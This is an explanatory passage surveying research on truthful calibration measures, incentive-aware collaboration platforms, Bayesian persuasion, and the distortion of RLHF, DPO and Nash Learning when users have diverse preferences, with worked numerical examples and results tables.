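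The constants in the proof multiply to a factor above 100,000, so the theorem alone provides little information about the incentive in a record of ordinary length. The theorem is valuable because this factor does not grow with T, whereas the gap under the older measures does. The measure is also complete and sound. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep it to order √T, even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts. Qiao and Gregory Valiant had proved that this rate is impossible for ECE.

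The truthfulness guarantee does not cover forecasts that influence the events. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which the first event is a fair coin flip. If the forecaster gives it probability 0, no later event occurs. Otherwise, every later event is also a fair coin flip. Honest forecasting incurs a penalty of order √T, while always forecasting 0 incurs at most a constant penalty. The researchers call this adversary contrived and note that any natural calibration measure would fail against it. Milder versions occur, for example when a forecast of a bank run helps cause one.

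### Replies and improvements

Two of the authors soon identified another weakness, which affects people who act on the forecasts. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster says 49.9% on every rainy day and 50.1% on every dry one. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Yet the smooth calibration error is only about 0.5, because the two forecasts are nearly equal and their errors cancel. The SSCE is below 7, less than the roughly 9 that an honest forecaster can expect from 1,000 fair coin flips.

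In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) therefore look for a measure that also limits the regret of anyone who acts on the forecasts. They prove that no complete measure can limit this regret and be truthful on every sequence. On some sequences, honest forecasting incurs a penalty of order T, while strategic forecasting incurs one of order √T. Their alternative takes the total error of all forecasts up to some threshold, chooses the threshold that makes this error largest, and samples the rounds as SSCE does. It limits users' regret and is truthful up to a constant factor if the events are independent. For dependent events, the truthfulness guarantee requires some random noise in each probability, similar to the noise that limits the adversary in Yang's work on smoothed online learning.

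Perfect truthfulness is possible if the forecaster must submit every forecast before seeing any outcome. The forecaster then cannot correct past errors, but under the older measures can still replace every forecast with the average of them all. This never raises the penalty, whatever the outcomes, although it discards what the forecaster knows about individual events. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, remove this incentive with a simple formula that splits the forecasts at a random cut-off, squares the total error on each side, adds the squares and averages over cut-offs. On average, each squared total error equals the squared bias of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes. The variances add up to the same amount wherever the split falls, so the forecaster can reduce only the bias, which is zero for honest forecasts. Lu, Wu and colleagues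 (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extended the approach to events with more than two possible outcomes.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proved that no complete and sound measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time, settling a question the 2024 paper had left open. Consider n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that every flip lands tails, an honest forecaster has n forecasts of 0.5 for heads and no heads, while one who keeps saying 0.5 through the certain events ends with a perfect record, because exactly half of the 2n predicted outcomes occurred. This argument covers measures that ignore the order of events, and the full proof shows a similar incentive to misreport under any other complete and sound measure.

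Because such histories are so rare, the gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which an honest forecaster's penalty is only 1 + exp(−Ω(T^(1−ε))) times the lowest possible penalty, for any ε between 0 and 1. It ignores smooth calibration error below an allowance for bad luck, then adds a small multiple of the squared error. This makes the measure less sensitive. In one version, the allowance for 10,000 forecasts is 0.1 per forecast, so someone who says 0.58 for every fair coin flip would receive a penalty only about 3% larger than an honest forecaster's. Under SSCE, the same bias would raise the penalty from about 28 to about 400, so the older measure is still better at detecting a moderate, steady bias in a record of that length.

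### A platform that knows more than its users

Yang's work on collaboration studies how to steer people by changing what they know, rather than how they are scored. For example, hospitals that train a shared medical model each want it to work for their own patients. Data from one hospital helps others with similar patients, but a hospital may not know which hospitals those are. The platform that runs the training may have this information. *Platforms for Efficient and Incentive-Aware Collaboration* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies how the platform should use it.

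In their model, n agents each have one task in a network. Each task needs one unit of effort, and effort on it also counts towards neighbouring tasks, at a rate between 0 and 1 that depends on the link. Everyone knows the shape of the network, but only the platform knows which agent is in which position, and the agents consider every arrangement equally likely. An outcome is *stable* if every task gets enough effort and no agent could do less without leaving their own task short.

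Suppose two linked centres each have 100 neighbours of their own, and agents benefit fully from their neighbours' effort. If both centres contribute one unit, everyone has enough, and total effort is 2. But each centre gets a full unit from the other, so it would rather stop contributing. If all 202 agents know their positions, the best stable outcome has one centre and the other centre's own 100 neighbours contributing one unit each, for a total of 101. If the platform reveals nothing, everyone contributes about a third of a unit, for a total of about 68.

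The platform can do better with private recommendations, which it draws from two plans:

- **Plan A:** the two centres work and the 200 outer agents rest.
- **Plan B:** the 200 outer agents work and the two centres rest.

Suppose it uses Plan B one time in ten and asks each agent told to work to contribute 0.92 units. Far more agents are told to work under Plan B, so an agent who gets this request has only an 8% chance of being a centre in Plan A, with a hard-working neighbour. They can expect about 0.08 units of help, so 0.92 is exactly the effort they need. An agent told to rest can expect slightly more than one unit of help. Nobody gains by deviating, and the expected total is about 20.

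That last expectation exceeds one only because an agent told to rest has about a one in 900 chance of being a centre in Plan B, who gets 92 units. The agent is almost certainly an outer agent, who gets only 0.92. If help beyond the first unit is worthless, as it might be for a model that is already accurate enough, the agent should not follow the recommendation.

The same idea works for every network in which all links count fully. Plan A becomes a small group of agents whose work covers everyone, and Plan B becomes a group with no links between its members. With partial links, two plans may fail. If the outer agents form triangles with links of strength 1/2, every scheme that recommends either rest or one fixed amount of work leads to total work of order n, even though two centres could cover everybody. A third plan solves this by recommending half a unit of work to each outer agent, who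 gets the other half from the two neighbours in their triangle.

The table gives the guaranteed ratio between the scheme's total and the best total, up to constant factors. With partial links, "the best total" means the best one in which nobody does more than they would need to do alone.

| Network | Recommended amounts, including zero | Ratio | Best possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links count fully | 2 | √n | Yes |
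| Link strengths above a fixed minimum | 3 | n^(2/3) | Yes |
| Any link strengths | 3 | n^(3/4) | Conjectured |

For 10,000 agents, these ratios are roughly 100, 460 and 1,000, which are large, but the ratio can be of order n with full disclosure. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that some scheme strictly beats full disclosure whenever stability increases the work required. Such a scheme may need up to n + 1 different recommendations when there are partial links, and it is not known whether a constant number is enough.

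These schemes work only if the recommendations stay private. In the two-centre network, an agent who was told to work and learned that another randomly chosen agent was resting would be about 90% sure that this was Plan A and would cut their effort from 0.92 to about 0.17.

Two further papers by Yang address this problem and another weakness of the standard persuasion model. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, drop the assumption that people respond exactly optimally. In their example, a third of a seller's apples are good. If the seller recommends every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones, a rational buyer follows the advice and buys almost two-thirds of the time, but a buyer who thinks only 32% of the apples are good never buys. They find that when the receiver may choose any nearly optimal action, recommending an action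 can give the sender only half of what a richer message would. An efficient algorithm can find the best scheme if there are few actions or few possible states of the world, but not in general unless P = NP. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption that private messages stay private. In an example with three buyers and a bad product, the seller's expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.002 if the most sceptical buyer shares their message. The seller can raise it to 0.22 by recommending a bad product less often and by randomly withholding some recommendations of a good one, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves the product bad. If each of n receivers may see k leaked messages, the sender's best payoff with private messages can exceed the best leak-proof payoff by a factor of order min(2ᵏ, n) when each extra buyer is worth more than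 the last, and of order k when each is worth less.

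## Whether alignment methods serve the average user

The forecasters and collaborators in the previous papers have reasons to hide what they know or hold back effort. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how a language model trained on the pooled preferences of people who want different things from it may serve them badly on average, even when they all answer honestly.

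Developers usually adapt a language model to its users with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a separate reward model to give answers scores that predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the language model before this stage.

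The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model. A user who values answers x and y at u(x) and u(y), on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers x with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, although choices become less random as β increases. At β = 10, a user almost always picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0, but the user picks an answer worth 0.05 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

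RLHF fits the scores r that make the observed choices most likely, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If all users had the same utilities, r would recover them up to scale and a constant. When users differ, RLHF still fits a single r, which describes what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, whose choices would best fit the pooled data and who may not resemble any real user.

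Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It treats the trained model as a reweighted reference model that gives x a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), for some constant λ. Substituting this into DPO's objective gives the same fitting problem as before, so all the results for RLHF in this analysis also hold for DPO.

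### A minority that cares more

Suppose β = 10 and there are two possible answers. One user in ten values A at 1 and B at 0. The others value A at 0 and B at 0.05.

| | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10% | 1 | 0 | almost 100% |
| Majority | 90% | 0 | 0.05 | 38% |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.045 | 44% |

A wins only 44% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for B. The mythical user values B about 0.024 more than A, but the real users value A 0.055 more than B on average. Choosing A would give them 2.2 times the average utility that B would.

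Any method that picks the majority winner makes this mistake, not just RLHF. A more sophisticated method could not reliably avoid it using only these data, because a population in which everybody values A at 0 and B at 0.024 would also choose A 44% of the time.

### Measuring the loss

The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. For a method f, as the number of comparisons grows without limit, it is

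dist(f) = sup [ max AvgUtil(π) / AvgUtil(f) ],

where the maximum covers every policy π (a probability distribution over answers) within a given distance τ of the reference model. The supremum covers all populations of users, reference models and distances. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of π(x) · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over all answers. Real systems use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two versions produce the same policies.

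Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for elections in which ballots only rank the candidates. In that setting, every deterministic voting rule has a distortion of at least order m² with m candidates, and some respected rules have infinite distortion. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig proposed applying the idea to RLHF in 2024. Gölz and colleagues later became the first to analyse it systematically for alignment methods. They changed the voting model by adding the limit on distance from the reference model and making choices random. The randomness helps because people who care little choose less consistently, so win rates carry some information about how strongly people feel. The best guarantee then depends on β and no longer grows with the number of answers.

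### The best possible guarantee

In the example, the ratio gets worse as the minority grows, until A starts to win. If 19.6% of users prefer A, A still narrowly loses. The averages are then 0.196 for A and 0.040 for B, a ratio of 4.9. A method could respond to such a close result by choosing at random. The general proof makes this ineffective by adding many more answers like B and balancing the groups so that every pair of answers ties. All the data are then fair coin flips, and with m answers a method has at most a 1 in m chance of finding the valuable one.

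If each user provides one comparison, therefore, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For large β this is (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. With several comparisons per user, patterns in one person's choices might identify the valuable answer. The bound still holds for any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other one head-to-head. RLHF satisfies this condition when the distance limit does not bind.

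*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this bound exactly. It uses the win rate for each pair of answers instead of scores. The method sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy within the permitted distance of the reference model and draw an answer from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers their answer minus the probability that the user prefers the opponent's. The method returns an equilibrium strategy for this game. If three answers beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixes them, whereas a reward model must rank them or score them equally.

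The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The rest of the proof limits how far the equilibrium policy's average utility can fall below that maximum. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest near zero, where, at β = 10, an extra 0.01 of utility raises the win rate by up to 2.5 percentage points. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the average increase is only 0.5 points per 0.01. Win rates can therefore overstate small gains relative to large ones by a factor of at most 5, which is also the maximum ratio between the best average utility and that of the Nash policy. The guarantee holds for any population, reference model, distance limit and way of sampling comparisons, as long as every pair has a positive probability of being sampled and there are enough data.

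When the distance limit does not bind, RLHF picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. This is a version of the Borda voting rule. If the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound and at least (1 − o(1))β. The table gives the values from the paper's formulas.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash Learning | RLHF without a distance limit |
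|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.00 |

Gölz and colleagues use the middle row as their illustration and consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

### Where RLHF can fail badly

With a distance limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. In one example, β = 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. One user in 2,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0.

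In a direct comparison, 73% of choices go to X over Y. But if Z makes up nearly all the training data, and X and Y each make up 0.01% of the sampled answers, almost every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. X wins about 37 in 100,000 of these comparisons and Y wins about 55, so Y gets the higher score. Y wins more often because the tiny minority always picks it, while X's small advantage makes little difference against an answer as popular as Z.

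This would be harmless if the language model could produce Z. But if the reference model almost never produces Z, the distance limit leaves only X and Y to choose from. RLHF then picks Y, which has an average utility of 0.0005, although X would have given 0.1, about 200 times as much. Nash Learning guarantees that this ratio is at most 5.

Nash Learning gets this case right because it uses the direct comparison between X and Y. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data, and at these sampling rates that pair comes up about once in 50 million comparisons. In practice, collecting better data would be easier than waiting for the pair to appear often enough for the method to work.

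If the two answers in a comparison are not independent draws, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound, even when the distance limit does not bind. The proof builds a chain of answers for three equally large groups of users. Everybody values the first answer at 1/3. With each later answer, the group that liked the previous one most loses all its utility, and each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of that amount. At β = 10, the second answer beats the first 55% to 45%, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.315. The next two averages are 0.285 and 0.246, and later ones tend to zero. If most comparisons in the data are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise at every step and RLHF chooses the last answer.

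Leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous replies, fits a single Bradley-Terry model to their choices. The top-ranked language model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because such rankings can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

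### Is RLHF a "decent utilitarian aligner"?

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues pointed this out and left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) largely settled the question for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

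Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the training data and its probability under the reference model. When the penalty for leaving the reference model is in what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch between the training data and the reference model, it is of order β, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not inherent in RLHF. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

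This narrows the first paper's result without contradicting it. In the full proof of the exponential bound, the reference model gives the popular answers a total probability below exp(−2e^β). This makes B exponential in β, so a loss of order βB is exponential too. At β = 10, the probability bound is a decimal with more than 19,000 zeros after the point, so this particular example would not arise in a real system.

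A moderate mismatch could still matter, because the probability of a long answer is a product over its words and small differences add up. If two models differ by 0.1 in log-probability at each of 500 words, the log ratio for the whole answer is 50. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may be far from it. Even with no mismatch, ordinary RLHF still has a lower bound of (1 − o(1))β, about twice the Nash guarantee when β is large.

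Before the reply appeared, Yang described the work in her December 2025 research summary in the collection by Gkatzelis and Hartline. She wrote that distortion reveals "failure modes" of methods such as RLHF, which can systematically misrepresent the average utility of diverse users, and that it can guide the design of more robust methods based on game-theoretic equilibrium. The first statement now needs the qualification about mismatched data. She takes no position on AI risk or AI policy in that summary, on her Rising Stars page or in the distortion paper.

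### What the utilities mean

The theorems compare one person's utility with another's, which choices alone cannot justify. The model assumes that β is the same for everybody, so inconsistent choices count as weak preferences. In the first example, the majority picks B 62% of the time, which under this assumption means that they barely care. But they might care a great deal and read carelessly. If they valued B at 0.5 and had a β of 1, they would make the same choices. The average utility would then be 0.45 for B and 0.1 for A, so the majority winner would be the right answer.

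The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Suppose the majority values A at 0.5 and B at 0.55. The differences in value are unchanged, so the comparisons are too, and A is still better by 0.055 on average. But the averages are now 0.55 for A and 0.495 for B, so the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.1. A high distortion therefore requires that most people get almost nothing from the answer the method picks, which is more plausible when that answer is useless than when both answers are decent.

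*The Sign Estimator* (2025), another paper on alignment with diverse users, defends adding up utilities by arguing that widely accepted axioms imply it. It acknowledges that the theorem is about preferences over gambles, while its own utilities are for outcomes that are certain. Such axioms can support maximising a sum, but a developer still needs a way to measure each person's utility on a common scale. Standard reward models typically learn from comparisons, but other kinds of feedback might help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) mentions numerical ratings, demonstrations and written critiques. Ratings would show strength of feeling more directly, but people use rating scales differently.

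The distortion paper also assumes that labellers report their comparisons honestly, which is unusual for Yang. Kleine Buening and colleagues have since studied labellers who misreport to influence the reward model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) formulates resistance to such manipulation, average utility and limits on harm as optimisation problems over the same set of possible impacts on users.

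### Different answers for different groups

So far, every user gets the same policy. If a company could identify the minority in the first example, it could give them A and everyone else B. Average utility would then be 0.145, more than any single policy can achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops this idea for services that know something about their users, such as their settings or past conversations.

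If the groups did not overlap, the company could run Nash Learning on each. But a user can be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60 at once, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations, most with little data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues keeps one policy per group, blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. It guarantees every group the same distortion bound that Nash Learning guarantees the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the distance limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is unchanged.

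The preprint of the distortion paper contains no experiments, but Brodkey and colleagues ran two. The first used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers turned each training respondent's ratings into one simulated comparison and measured utility with held-out respondents' ratings. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over repeated runs, when simulated users always choose the option they rated higher.

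| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash Learning for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Always choosing the higher-rated option corresponds to an infinite β, where the theory gives no guarantee. But even the worst-off group under Nash Learning lost only about a quarter of its achievable utility, so these populations were far from the worst case. In the coffee study, Nash Learning raised average utility compared with the uniform choice but lowered it for several groups. Gölz and colleagues had noted that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. The main comparisons leave out RLHF, so they do not test whether its theoretical disadvantage appears with real preferences.
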